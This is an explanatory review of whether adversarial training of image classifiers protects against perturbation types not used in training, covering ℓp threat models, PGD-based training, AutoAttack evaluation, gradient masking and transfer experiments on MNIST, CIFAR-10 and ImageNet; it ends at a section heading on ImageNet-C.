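# Does adversarial training of image classifiers protect against perturbation types not used in training?

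## Perturbation types, adversarial training and what transfer means

An image classifier is a program, today usually a neural network, that takes the colour values of a picture and returns a label such as "dog" or "truck". An adversarial example is an input that somebody has deliberately changed so that the classifier gets it wrong, even though its true label is the same. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They took photographs that AlexNet, a well-known network of the time, recognised correctly, and used optimisation to find a very small change to each that would make the network return a label they had chosen. The changed photographs look the same as the originals to a person, but AlexNet labelled every one in the published sample an ostrich.

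Adversarial training is the main defence. It trains the network on attacked images, generated anew against the current model at each step. Whoever trains the network must first choose which changes the attacks may make, and the usual choice has been a small, bounded change to every pixel. The resulting classifier may or may not also withstand warped, recoloured or oddly compressed images, which were not used in its training.

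Transfer to new perturbation types matters for AI safety because developers can train only against failures they have found or imagined, and attackers can use others. *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of online advertisers who perturb the pixels of their ads to get past ad blockers trained on the previous generation of ads. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) points out that a defender must show that no attack works, while an attacker needs to find only one that does. The problem also extends beyond images. Robey's thesis, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2024), covers both image perturbations and jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a language model to produce objectionable output.

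### Perturbation types and budgets

A perturbation type, which papers often call a threat model, is a rule for how an attacker may change an image. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) defines a set S of allowed changes δ for each image x. An attack succeeds if it finds any δ in S for which the classifier mislabels x + δ. The budget ε is the largest change the perturbation type allows, measured in that type's units.

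Most research uses three types that differ only in how they measure the size of a change to the colour values:

- ℓ∞ perturbations: no single value may move by more than ε.
- ℓ2 perturbations: the Euclidean length of the whole change (the square root of the sum of squares) may not exceed ε.
- ℓ1 perturbations: the absolute changes may not add up to more than ε.

An ℓ∞ attacker makes small changes across the whole image, an ℓ1 attacker can do best by changing a few pixel values a lot, and an ℓ2 attacker's changes fall between these two patterns.

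Other types do not fit this scheme. *Spatially Transformed Adversarial Examples* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) describes a spatial warping attack that gives each pixel a small displacement and penalises neighbours that move in different directions. *Functional Adversarial Attacks* (Laidlaw and Feizi, 2019) presents a recolouring attack that applies one function to the colour of every pixel, so that all the reds may turn light red together. *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) adds a JPEG-space attack, which puts the ℓ∞ limit on the frequency coefficients that JPEG compression computes from an image and leaves the pixels unconstrained. Each attack still has a set of allowed images and a budget, but a warp measured in pixels of displacement and a colour change measured in brightness have no common unit, so comparing them requires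 calibrating the budgets.

Even among the three ℓ types, the sets differ more than their similar definitions suggest. CIFAR-10, the most common test bed, consists of small photographs in ten classes. Each photograph has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 values in total, here scaled to between 0 and 1. The usual budgets are 8/255 for ℓ∞ (eight steps on the 0–255 scale of ordinary image files), 0.5 for ℓ2 and 12 for ℓ1. For each budget, the table gives the largest perturbation size allowed under each of the three measures.

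| Allowed set | Largest change to one value | Largest ℓ2 length | Largest ℓ1 sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 | 0.031 | 1.74 | 96.4 |
| ℓ2 budget of 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 27.7 |
| ℓ1 budget of 12 | 1 | 3.46 | 12 |

If an attacker changes all 3,072 values by the ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 (about 0.031), the change has an ℓ2 length of 8/255 × √3072, or about 1.74, which is three and a half times the ℓ2 limit of 0.5. An ℓ2 attacker can change a single value by the full 0.5, sixteen times the ℓ∞ limit. So neither set of allowed changes contains the other, and the same holds for every pair in the table. Croce and Hein (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single l_p-Threat Models*, note that researchers choose the limits this way because robustness on a larger set would otherwise imply robustness on any smaller set inside it.

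So robustness to one set of perturbations does not guarantee robustness to all of another. But the sets overlap. An ℓ2 change of length 0.5 spread evenly over the picture moves each value by only 0.009, which is well inside the ℓ∞ limit, so a classifier robust to ℓ∞ perturbations is also robust to that change. This overlap alone should produce some transfer between the ℓ types, even if the network has learned nothing general about robustness. Warps overlap much less with the ℓ sets. Xiao and colleagues observe that shifting a picture by a single pixel produces a large ℓ2 distance, although nobody would notice the shift.

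### How adversarial training works

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the average loss small. The loss L(θ, x, y) is a number that grows as the network gives less probability to the correct label y of image x. Mądry and colleagues replaced the loss on the image itself with the worst loss anywhere in the allowed set:

min over θ of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max over δ ∈ S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here E is the average over images and their labels. The inner maximisation attacks the current network, and the outer minimisation trains it. If the whole expression came close to zero, no change in S would fool the network, whatever method an attacker used to look for one. The expression places no condition on changes outside S.

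Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network. The standard approximation is projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats one simple step. For ℓ∞ perturbations the step is

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xᵗ, y)) )

Suppose a colour value is 0.500 and the step size α is 2/255. The attacker adds 2/255, giving 0.508, if the gradient ∇ₓL shows that raising the value would raise the loss, and subtracts 2/255 if raising it would lower the loss. The other 3,071 values change in the same step, each in its own direction. The projection Π then moves any value outside its allowed band back to the nearest edge. The band for this value runs from 0.469 to 0.531, so four steps in one direction from the original image reach the edge and a fifth changes nothing. For ℓ2 perturbations, the attacker follows the gradient itself instead of its sign, and shrinks the total change whenever its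 length exceeds ε.

For each weight update, the program draws a batch of images, starts each one at a random point inside its allowed set and runs several PGD steps with the weights held fixed. It then computes the loss on the attacked images, using their true labels, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. It attacks the next batch using the new weights. With seven PGD steps, as in the CIFAR-10 experiments of Mądry and colleagues, each update needs about eight passes through the network, where ordinary training needs one. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) reports that training on adversarial examples had at first been impractical because the optimisation inside the training loop took so much computation.

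Danskin's theorem implies that lowering the loss at one attacked point also lowers the worst-case loss, provided the function is smooth and the attack finds the true maximum. Neither condition quite holds for real networks. Mądry and colleagues used the theorem as a guide and also relied on the observation that the loss on attacked images fell steadily during training.

Their large CIFAR-10 network classified 95.2% of test images correctly after ordinary training. After adversarial training with perturbations of up to 8/255, it classified 87.3% correctly when the images were unchanged and 45.8% under a twenty-step PGD attack. Small networks did worse. Some that were trained against PGD predicted the same class for every image, although they could learn the task from unattacked images. Later methods and larger networks have raised accuracy under attack. *Auto-ART* (2026) lists several CIFAR-10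 models with 63% to 66% at the same perturbation budget, under a stronger attack.

### Measuring robustness

Clean accuracy is the share of test images a model classifies correctly without an attack, and robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under a stated attack. Robust accuracy is an upper bound on the share of test images the model would classify correctly under every allowed perturbation, because an attack can fail to find an adversarial example that exists.

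When an attack misses adversarial examples that exist, the most common reason is gradient masking. PGD follows the gradient towards higher loss. If a defence makes the gradient vanish, randomises it or makes the loss bumpy around each image, PGD gets stuck even though adversarial examples remain close by. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at a leading conference in 2018 and found that seven depended on this effect. They broke six of those completely and one partly. Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training was one of the two exceptions. Something is wrong with an evaluation if a single-step attack beats a multi-step one, if random search finds adversarial examples that gradient search missed, or if accuracy stays above zero when the perturbation budget is unlimited. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) includes checks of this kind in a list for authors, which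 also requires them to state the perturbation type precisely and report clean accuracy.

Adversarially trained networks can still have masked gradients when they are tested on another perturbation type. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, found that networks trained against ℓ∞ attacks on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, had masked gradients for attacks in other norms. A good score on an unfamiliar type can therefore mean either that protection carried over or that the attack failed to find adversarial examples that exist.

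Robustness to ℓ∞ and ℓ2 perturbations is usually checked with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks introduced in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020). Two are versions of PGD that adjust the step size automatically, starting large and halving it when progress stalls. One maximises cross-entropy, the usual training loss, but the gradient of this loss can shrink to zero when the network is very confident. The other avoids this problem by using a loss that does not depend on the scale of the network's output scores. The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest change that alters the predicted label, and the fourth, Square Attack, uses random search instead of gradients. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail.

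One CIFAR-10 model kept 79.7% accuracy against the cross-entropy version alone, but only 40.2% against the full bundle. Across 49 published models with deterministic outputs, AutoAttack gave a lower accuracy than the original paper for all but one, and the drop exceeded ten percentage points for 13. RobustBench, the main public leaderboard for robust classifiers, uses AutoAttack for its rankings, and *VanillaBench* (2026) describes it as widely accepted.

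Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack as a minimum test of robustness. In the same year, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, broke thirteen published defences with attacks designed for each one, and reported that no single strategy would have worked on all of them. AutoAttack also does not cover warps, recolouring or JPEG-space changes, so the reliability of results on those types depends on how strong each study's own attack is. In their transfer experiments, Kang and colleagues ran the warping attack for 100 steps at test time, twice as many as the other attacks, and were still not confident that the optimisation problem was solved.

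Robust accuracy against several perturbation types can be summarized in two ways. Average accuracy is the mean of the robust accuracies for each type. Union accuracy is the share of test images that a model classifies correctly under every attack in the set, which is the relevant measure if the attacker can choose the type after seeing the image. The two can differ widely. A network that Croce and Hein trained only against ℓ∞ perturbations scored 48.1% under ℓ∞ attack, 59.8% under ℓ2 and 7.7% under ℓ1, so its average accuracy was 38.5%, while its union accuracy was 7.7%.

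### What counts as transfer

A robust model can fail to generalise to new images, to a new attack algorithm, or to a new perturbation type, and researchers do not always specify which kind of generalisation they mean.

Failure on new images means that a model withstands an attack on its training images but not on test images, even though the attack and the allowed set of perturbations are the same. This generalization problem is familiar in machine learning but more severe under adversarial attack. Robust overfitting, in which robust accuracy on test images falls as training continues, is one example.

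A new attack algorithm may search the same allowed set more thoroughly than the one used in training. Mądry and colleagues observed this when they trained networks at large budgets on the fast gradient sign method, which takes a single full-size gradient step. The networks adapted to that narrow family of examples and had no robustness to PGD, even though PGD's examples lay within the same set. Training on PGD itself did much better. When they restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around an image, the final losses were tightly clustered, and they conjectured that a network robust to PGD would be robust to any attack that relies on gradients. The conjecture has held up reasonably well for their own model, whose CIFAR-10 accuracy fell from a reported 47.0% to 44.0% under AutoAttack. Where such failures do occur, they happen because training solved the inner maximisation poorly, since the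 objective already covered those images.

The training objective does not cover perturbation types that were left out of training. Kang and colleagues call an attack unforeseen if the designer of the defence did not know of it and it leaves the true label unchanged. Transfer of robustness is a gain in accuracy against one perturbation type that results from training against another. The gain is measured relative to the same network after ordinary training, since any model keeps decent accuracy under a weak attack. It is also useful to compare with a network trained directly on the new type, which shows roughly how much protection was achievable.

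Transfer of attacks, which papers often call just "transferability", keeps the perturbation type fixed and changes the model. An attacker builds adversarial examples on a network they control and tries them on one they cannot inspect. Szegedy and colleagues found that many of their examples fooled networks with different layers or different training images. A change in one kind of transfer need not come with a change in the other. Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025), in *Defense That Attacks*, built ℓ∞ examples on eight source networks and tested them on sixteen others. Adversarially trained targets kept 48.1% accuracy when the examples came from ordinary networks, and 13.2% when they came from other adversarially trained ones.

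## Experiments that train on one perturbation type and test on others

The most direct way to measure transfer of robustness is to train a network against one perturbation type and attack it with another. If the experimenter keeps the architecture, images and training schedule fixed, any difference from an ordinarily trained network must come from the attacks used in training. Repeating this for every pair of types gives a grid, with a row for each trained network and a column for each attack. In the first, simpler experiments, researchers took an existing ℓ∞-trained network and tested it on a different perturbation type.

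### Early tests on ℓ∞-trained networks

In 2017 Mądry and colleagues trained an MNIST network that kept more than 89% accuracy against the strongest attacks they tried, and invited others to break it. They had trained it against ℓ∞ changes of up to 0.3, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, and the challenge held attackers to the same limit. In *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with L₁-based Adversarial Examples*, Sharma and Chen (2017) dropped that limit and used the elastic-net attack, which searches for an image that fools the network while keeping down a weighted sum of the ℓ1 and squared ℓ2 sizes of the change. The ℓ1 term favours large changes to a few pixels over small changes to many.

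They built the attacked digits on three ordinary networks and then tested them on the defended one. At a mild setting of the attack, 39.9% of 1,000 test digits fooled the defended network, and at a stronger setting 94.5% did. Without the ℓ1 term, the same two settings gave 4.9% and 71.3%. The successful images were far outside the range of perturbations used in training, since their most-changed pixel had moved by 0.8 on average at the mild setting and 0.97 at the stronger one. The experiment therefore found perturbations that the network's robustness did not cover, but it can't show whether ℓ∞ training helped against them, because it did not compare the defended network with an ordinary one under the same perturbation limit.

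Sharma and Chen also tried to fix this by training with a larger ℓ∞ budget. At 0.4, accuracy fell to 11.35% on both attacked and unattacked digits, which is what a network would score by labelling every test digit a 1. A budget of 0.5 makes the task impossible, because the attacker can turn every pixel the same grey.

Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018), in *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, compared Mądry's network with an ordinary one by running many attacks on both. They counted a network as failing on a digit if any attack succeeded. The attacks included ℓ0 attacks, which limit how many pixels change but not how much each pixel changes.

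| Attack limit | Ordinary network | ℓ∞-trained network |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 99.1% | 98.8% |
| ℓ∞ change of 0.3 | 0% | 88% |
| ℓ2 change of 1.5 | 8% | 35% |
| ℓ0 change of 12 pixels | 19% | 0% |

Some protection carried over to ℓ2 attacks. But the adversarially trained network was more vulnerable to ℓ0 attacks than the network without adversarial training. The median number of pixels an attacker had to change to fool it was four, compared with nine for the other network.

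The ℓ2 figure depends heavily on the attack used to measure it. At the ℓ2 limit, the ℓ∞-trained network kept 88% accuracy under an iterated gradient attack but 37% under the Boundary Attack, which uses only predicted labels and no gradients. This gap reflects the gradient masking that Tramèr and Boneh later reported on the same dataset. Someone using only gradient attacks would have concluded that ℓ∞ robustness transfers almost fully to ℓ2.

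MNIST is also a poor guide to photographs because nearly all its pixels are black or white. Schott and colleagues trained an ordinary network on digits with every pixel rounded to black or white. It scored 64% at the ℓ∞ limit and 3% at the ℓ2 limit, so rounding pixels can produce high ℓ∞ robustness on MNIST without adversarial training.

Rotations and shifts are even less like ℓ∞ perturbations. In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) let an attacker rotate an image by up to 30 degrees and shift it by up to three pixels in each direction. The attacker has only three numbers to choose, so it can try a grid of 775 combinations (31 angles, five horizontal shifts and five vertical shifts) and keep any that fools the network. The researchers also ran a gradient search over the same three numbers. Adversarial training on ℓ∞ perturbations helped against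 one of these attacks and hurt against the other.

| Dataset and search method | Ordinary network | ℓ∞-trained network |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, gradient search | 79.8% | 81.2% |
| MNIST, full grid | 26.0% | 1.2% |
| CIFAR-10, gradient search | 62.7% | 33.2% |
| CIFAR-10, full grid | 2.8% | 6.0% |

On MNIST, ℓ∞ training appears harmless to accuracy on rotated and shifted images when a gradient search chooses the rotations and shifts, but testing the full grid shows a large drop in accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the gradient search suggests a large drop, but the full grid shows a gain of three points. The gradient search gets stuck because the loss surface for rotations and shifts has many low peaks and flat regions.

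Shifts caused most of the accuracy loss on MNIST. Under shifts alone, the ordinary network was 89.8% accurate and the ℓ∞-trained one 34.1%, while under rotations alone the two were within about a percentage point of each other. Engstrom and colleagues got much better protection by training networks on the worst of ten random rotations and shifts of each image, which raised accuracy under the full grid to 97.3% on MNIST and 69.2% on CIFAR-10.

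### A grid of 32 attacks

These early papers tested one kind of training, at one budget, on small images. In May 2019 Kang and colleagues reported a much larger experiment in *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types*. They used ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer image network, and 100 of the 1,000 classes in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The images were 224 × 224 pixels, a size they thought the warping and JPEG-space attacks needed to work properly.

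Kang and colleagues used five types of attack: ℓ∞, ℓ2, ℓ1, JPEG-space changes and elastic warping, which smooths the pixels' displacements so that neighbours move together. Each type had six or seven budgets, each double the previous one, for a total of 32 attacks. They trained networks against each type over its range of budgets and tested every trained network on all 32 attacks.

All the attacks were targeted, so the attacker had to make the network return a specific wrong label, picked at random from the other 99. This is harder than causing any mistake, so the accuracies are higher than they would be under untargeted attacks. During training, the budget for each attack varied at random between zero and the maximum.

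The range of budgets matters because a network's robustness to weak and strong attacks can differ greatly. For example, an ℓ2-trained network might have high accuracy under a mild warp but very low accuracy under a severe one. An experimenter who tested only one of these warps might conclude that the ℓ2 training transferred, or that it didn't transfer at all, and couldn't check that conclusion from a single column of the grid.

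Kang and colleagues used their own data to show how the choice of budgets can mislead. They cut the smaller budgets from the ℓ1, warping and JPEG columns and the larger ones from the ℓ∞ and ℓ2 columns. In the shortened grid, ℓ1 attacks looked stronger than ℓ∞, ℓ2 or JPEG attacks, and training on the other types appeared to give almost no protection against warping. Both impressions were false. With the small budgets restored, training on other types did protect against weak warps.

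Two proposed rules set the range of attack budgets. At the smallest budget, a network trained against the attack should classify attacked images about as accurately as an ordinary network classifies unattacked ones. At the largest, the attack should either substantially reduce the accuracy of a network trained against it or change the images enough to confuse people.

Even with a sensible range, nobody knows whether doubling a warp is equivalent to doubling an ℓ∞ change, so Kang and colleagues drew only conclusions that would hold however the scales were stretched. Networks trained against warping were more accurate against warping than against the other attacks. When the training budget reached 4 or more, accuracy generally rose against warps of that strength and fell against all the other attacks. Rescaling the budgets cannot turn a fall into a rise, so this is good evidence that heavy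 training on one type can reduce robustness to others.

They also concluded that ℓ2 training is a better choice than the more popular ℓ∞ training. They compared ℓ∞ budgets from 1 to 16 (in steps of the 0–255 colour scale) with ℓ2 budgets from 300 to 4,800. The ℓ2-trained networks were slightly less accurate against ℓ∞ attacks but more accurate against all other attacks.

Some of this advantage may arise because the ℓ2-trained network was trained on a broader range of changes. A photograph in this experiment has 150,528 colour values. An ℓ2 budget of 4,800 allows an attacker to change every value by about 12, which is most of what an ℓ∞ budget of 16 permits, or to make far larger changes in one small area, which the ℓ∞ budget does not permit. On CIFAR-10, by contrast, the usual ℓ2 limit is less than a third of the ℓ2 length that a perturbation can reach under the usual ℓ∞ limit, so there is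 no reason to expect the same result.

### Scoring transfer against direct training

An accuracy of 40% under attack can be excellent or poor, depending on how hard the attack is to resist. Kang and colleagues used a metric that accounts for this in the first version of *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, from 2019 and 2020 (a 2023 rewrite uses a different metric). They added three attacks, which simulate fog, simulate snow, and overlay the image with a striped texture called Gabor noise. The attacker optimises each effect instead of drawing it at random. Kang and colleagues trained 48 networks and tested them against all eight attack types.

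Their score, Unforeseen Attack Robustness or UAR, compares a network with the best that direct training achieves. For an attack type A and six budgets ε₁ to ε₆:

UAR(A) = 100 × [Acc(A, ε₁) + … + Acc(A, ε₆)] / [ATA(A, ε₁) + … + ATA(A, ε₆)]

Acc is the accuracy of the scored network under attack A at a given budget. ATA, or adversarial training accuracy, is the highest accuracy that any network trained against A reached at that budget. A score of 100 means that the network is as accurate under the attack, on average across budgets, as the best networks trained against it. For ℓ∞, the six ATA values range from 84.6% at the smallest budget to 12.9% at the largest and average about 60%, so a network that averages 30% would score 50.

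For each of the other types, Kang and colleagues chose the set of six budgets whose reference accuracies were closest to those for ℓ∞. They then averaged a network's scores over ℓ1, warping, JPEG, fog, snow and Gabor noise, leaving out ℓ∞ and ℓ2 because defenders commonly train on those. The table's last column gives this average.

| Training attack and budget | Clean accuracy | UAR on ℓ∞ | UAR on ℓ2 | Mean UAR on six held-out types |
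|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.7% | 7.3 | 17.2 | 14.0 |
| ℓ∞, 1 | 86.2% | 46.4 | 54.2 | 30.7 |
| ℓ∞, 4 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 73.6 | 42.3 |
| ℓ∞, 8 | 79.8% | 82.6 | 72.0 | 42.2 |
| ℓ∞, 16 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 60.0 | 37.5 |
| ℓ∞, 32 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 41.9 | 31.8 |
| ℓ2, 600 | 84.7% | 61.9 | 71.6 | 40.0 |
| ℓ2, 1,200 | 82.3% | 72.9 | 82.0 | 46.8 |
| ℓ2, 2,400 | 76.8% | 79.6 | 88.5 | 50.7 |
| ℓ2, 4,800 | 68.3% | 80.4 | 87.7 | 50.5 |

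Adversarial training protects against perturbation types not used in training. Even the weakest ℓ∞ training more than doubled the mean score on held-out types and lowered clean accuracy by half a point. But training directly on the tested type gave much higher scores, all above 80 and often above 90.

As the ℓ∞ budget grew from 4 to 32, the score on ℓ∞ rose from 72 to 88, while the held-out mean fell from 42 to 32. Tests on ℓ∞ alone would have shown steady improvement over most of that range. In a summary on OpenAI's website, Kang and colleagues plotted a similar pattern for one pair of attacks: hardening a network against ℓ∞ first raised and then lowered its accuracy against an ℓ1 attack.

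Kang and colleagues took the decline to mean that the network was fitting ℓ∞ changes and losing generality. Strong training also lowers clean accuracy, which lowers every other score, and this probably explains part of the decline. It can't explain all of it, because the network trained at the largest ℓ2 budget had even lower clean accuracy, 68.3%, yet its held-out mean was 50.5.

At equal clean accuracy, ℓ2 training has hardly any advantage over ℓ∞ training when budgets are small. Interpolating between the ℓ2 networks at budgets 600 and 1,200 gives a held-out mean of about 42 at 83.9% clean accuracy, the same as ℓ∞ training at budget 4. The advantage appears only at larger budgets, which lower clean accuracy further. Increasing the ℓ2 budget then improves protection against perturbation types not used in training, but increasing the ℓ∞ budget does not.

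The network trained on ℓ2 perturbations at budget 2,400 beat an ordinary network on every held-out type except fog. It did better even on warping, snow and Gabor noise, which look nothing like a small ℓ2 change, so overlap between the sets of allowed images probably doesn't explain all of the improvement. Training on ℓ∞ and ℓ2 together roughly doubled the computation and raised the best mean only from 50.7 to 50.9.

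Transfer between ℓ2 and ℓ∞ was also uneven. The ℓ2 network at budget 2,400 scored 79.6 on ℓ∞ attacks, whereas the ℓ∞ network that was best on its own type scored only 60.0 on ℓ2. Raising the warping budget in training from 2 to 4 to 8 raised the score on warping from 68 to 81 to 91 but lowered the score on ℓ∞ from 37 to 36 to 31. A network with no adversarial training scores 7.3 on ℓ∞. This gives context for the harm that Kang and colleagues reported in May 2019, because a network trained on strong warps can be less robust to ℓ∞ attacks than one trained on milder warps and still be much more robust than one with no adversarial training.

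A middling UAR is little guide to robustness against strong attacks, because reference accuracies are highest at small budgets and those budgets account for most of the score. A network that matched the ℓ∞ reference at the three smallest budgets and failed on every image at the three largest would still score 67.

The budgets were also only approximately matched. Direct training still reached 64.7% against the strongest fog, but only 1.1% against the strongest JPEG attack. The division in the formula partly corrects for this, but strong fog and strong JPEG attacks still differ considerably in difficulty.

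Training without adversarial examples can also give some protection against unforeseen attacks. AugMix is a training method that blends several randomly altered copies of each picture. Kang and colleagues tested a ResNet-50 trained this way on the full ImageNet, and its held-out mean was 23.2, compared with 13.2 for a plain ResNet-50. Its clean accuracy was also slightly higher, at 95.1% compared with 94.2%. Training a larger network on about a billion images raised the held-out mean by less, from 13.4 to 19.0.

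AugMix raised the score on warping from 24.9 to 38.8 and on snow from 11.9 to 24.7, but the score on JPEG attacks stayed at 1.8. Since ordinary data augmentation can add ten points, a modest rise against unfamiliar attacks is weak evidence that a network has learned anything specific to adversarial robustness. Such a general effect is less likely to explain the rise to 50 under ℓ2 training.

### Newer and larger networks

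Both grids used ResNet-50, a design from 2015. Singh, Croce and Hein (2023), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, asked how much the architecture matters. They trained several newer networks on all 1,000 ImageNet classes, using only ℓ∞ attacks of up to 4/255. They then used AutoAttack to test these networks and others from earlier work, with limits of 4/255 for ℓ∞, 2 for ℓ2 and 75 for ℓ1.

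Two families of network stand out in their results. Vision transformers (ViTs) split an image into patches and exchange information between all of them. ConvNeXts are modernised ResNets, which pass small filters over the image. The suffixes S and T mark small versions, and B marks larger ones with nearly 90 million weights.

| ℓ∞-trained network | ℓ∞ accuracy | ℓ2 accuracy | ℓ1 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
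| ResNet-50 | 35.5% | 18.2% | 3.9% |
| ViT-S | 36.6% | 41.4% | 21.8% |
| ConvNeXt-T, patch stem | 37.1% | 28.9% | 8.8% |
| ConvNeXt-T, convolutional stem | 37.6% | 40.2% | 18.6% |
| ConvNeXt-B, convolutional stem | 56.1% | 49.1% | 23.3% |
| ViT-B, convolutional stem | 54.7% | 56.3% | 32.1% |

The ResNet-50 and the ViT-S in the first two rows come from the same earlier study and were trained for the same number of epochs. They are almost equally accurate on the perturbation type used in training, but the ViT-S is more than twice as accurate as the ResNet-50 on ℓ2 perturbations and more than five times as accurate on ℓ1 perturbations.

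The two small ConvNeXts differ only in the stem, the first few layers that turn pixels into features. The standard patch stem divides the image into separate 4 × 4 squares. Singh and colleagues replaced it with two layers of small overlapping filters, which barely increased the network's size. Accuracy against ℓ∞ perturbations changed by half a point, while accuracy against ℓ1 perturbations doubled. They found similar gains in the other architectures they tested and left the reason as an open question.

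A change to training can also improve robustness to the perturbation type used in training while reducing robustness to others. Adding heavy data augmentation when training a ConvNeXt-T with the patch stem raised ℓ∞ accuracy from 41.6% to 46.5%, but lowered ℓ2 accuracy from 42.4% to 38.1% and ℓ1 accuracy from 18.9% to 14.9%. With the convolutional stem, the same augmentation improved all three.

These results make it hard to state a single rate of transfer from ℓ∞ to ℓ2, because the rate depends on the network, and details that barely affect accuracy on the training type can double it. But the experiment is narrower than the grids of Kang and colleagues. It doesn't test warps or weather, and it has no networks trained on ℓ2 or ℓ1 for comparison. The ℓ2 limit is also rather mild for images of this size. A change of length 2, spread evenly, moves each colour value by about 1.3/255, a third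 of what the networks trained on. This helps to explain how ViT-B could be more accurate on ℓ2 perturbations than on the ℓ∞ perturbations it was trained on.

### Experiments from 2025 and 2026

More recent work studies what a defender should do when robustness doesn't transfer. In *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025) study the case where somebody publishes a new attack after a defender has deployed an adversarially trained network. They use twelve attacks: ℓ2, ℓ∞, spatial warping, recolouring, and eight from the later version of Kang and colleagues' benchmark. Their datasets are CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (similar small photographs in 100 classes) and ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet.

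The defender trains for 100 epochs against the first attack and then for ten more after a new one appears. Dai and colleagues found that the network generalised poorly to the new type after the first stage, and that further training on the new type alone reduced its robustness to the old one. On CIFAR-10, for example, a network trained on ℓ2 attacks lost some of its ℓ2 robustness when it went on to train on warping. The earlier grids could not show this loss because each network in them was trained from scratch.

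Their remedy is to penalise the network during training whenever an attack moves its raw output scores far from those for the clean image. In a sequence that included ℓ2, warping and recolouring, the penalty raised union accuracy over those three types by 5.48 percentage points. Adding random noise instead of an optimised attack also improved generalisation at the first stage, but keeping robustness during the second required the optimised attack. Most of these tests used one standard budget for each attack type, although part of the work on further training added larger ones, so the results are open to the objection about single budgets that Kang and colleagues raised in 2019.

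*Deepfake detectors are DUMB* (2026) shows how easily a network can learn the marks of one attack. It reports on five detectors, which classify pictures of faces as real or generated, trained against PGD, the single-step fast gradient sign method (FGSM), or a third attack called FPBA. PGD fooled the detectors trained on PGD at most 0.3% of the time, but FGSM fooled one of them 7% of the time and the other four between 24% and 43%. Training on FGSM cut FGSM's success rate to 1.4% or less, but PGD still succeeded between 52% and 72% of the time on four of the five detectors.

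PGD and FGSM are attack algorithms, not perturbation types. FGSM is the weaker attack, so a detector that is truly robust to PGD should also resist FGSM at the same budget. The detectors probably learned to recognise traces left by a particular attack, which is also the paper's preferred explanation. When that happens, a good score on the training attack isn't evidence of robustness even to that perturbation type, and there is little robustness to transfer to other types.

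The standard test still uses the perturbation type seen in training. In *Robustness Meets Uncertainty*, Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt (2026) compare a wide range of adversarial training methods on CIFAR-10. They also test on common corruptions, which are random distortions, but their headline measure of robustness averages clean accuracy with accuracy under AutoAttack. An average like this would not have shown the decline that Kang and colleagues saw on held-out types as the ℓ∞ budget grew.

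### Limits of the grid design

In these grids, the training attack causes the change in robustness, because everything else stays fixed. It is less certain how far the pattern extends to other settings.

An average over held-out perturbation types depends on which types the researchers chose. AugMix would have scored considerably better if Kang and colleagues had replaced JPEG attacks with a second kind of warp, and there is no agreed population of attacks from which to draw a fair sample. For readers concerned with a particular attacker, the scores on individual attack types are more informative than the mean.

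The results also depend on the strength of each attack. Kang and colleagues repeated part of their grid with new random seeds, and ran the attacks for 50 steps instead of 200. Neither change made much difference, which rules out bad luck and a simple shortage of steps. Gradient masking could still explain the results, since an attack that follows a useless gradient for 50 steps will do no better in 200. Schott's and Engstrom's results both changed qualitatively when the attacker stopped relying on gradients, but a search without gradients takes far more computation for a warp with thousands of displacements than for a rotation and a shift.

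The grids also test only one perturbation type at a time. Engstrom and colleagues combined ℓ∞ changes with rotations and shifts, and found that the accuracy losses roughly added up. An attacker who can combine types will therefore reduce accuracy more than any single column shows.

The experiments that cover the most perturbation types use the oldest networks. Kang and colleagues adversarially trained only ResNet-50 and the smaller ResNet-56, and Singh and colleagues found that ℓ∞ robustness transferred unusually poorly to ℓ2 and ℓ1 in ResNet-50. ResNet-50's low scores on the more unusual perturbation types may partly reflect the network rather than adversarial training itself.

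## Tests with random distortions such as blur, fog and noise

Random distortions, such as blur or simulated fog, don't depend on the classifier being tested. Tests with them measure how often a classifier fails in ordinary bad conditions, while the grids of attacks measure how often it fails when somebody is searching for a failure. Random tests also take little compute, and gradient masking cannot inflate their scores because they don't use gradients.

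Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, define the difference formally. For a set C of distortions, a classifier's corruption robustness is

E over c in C of [ probability that f(c(x)) = y ]

where f(c(x)) is the predicted label for the distorted image and y is the true label. Adversarial robustness replaces this average over distortions with a minimum over every change within the budget.

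### ImageNet-C and CIFAR-10-C

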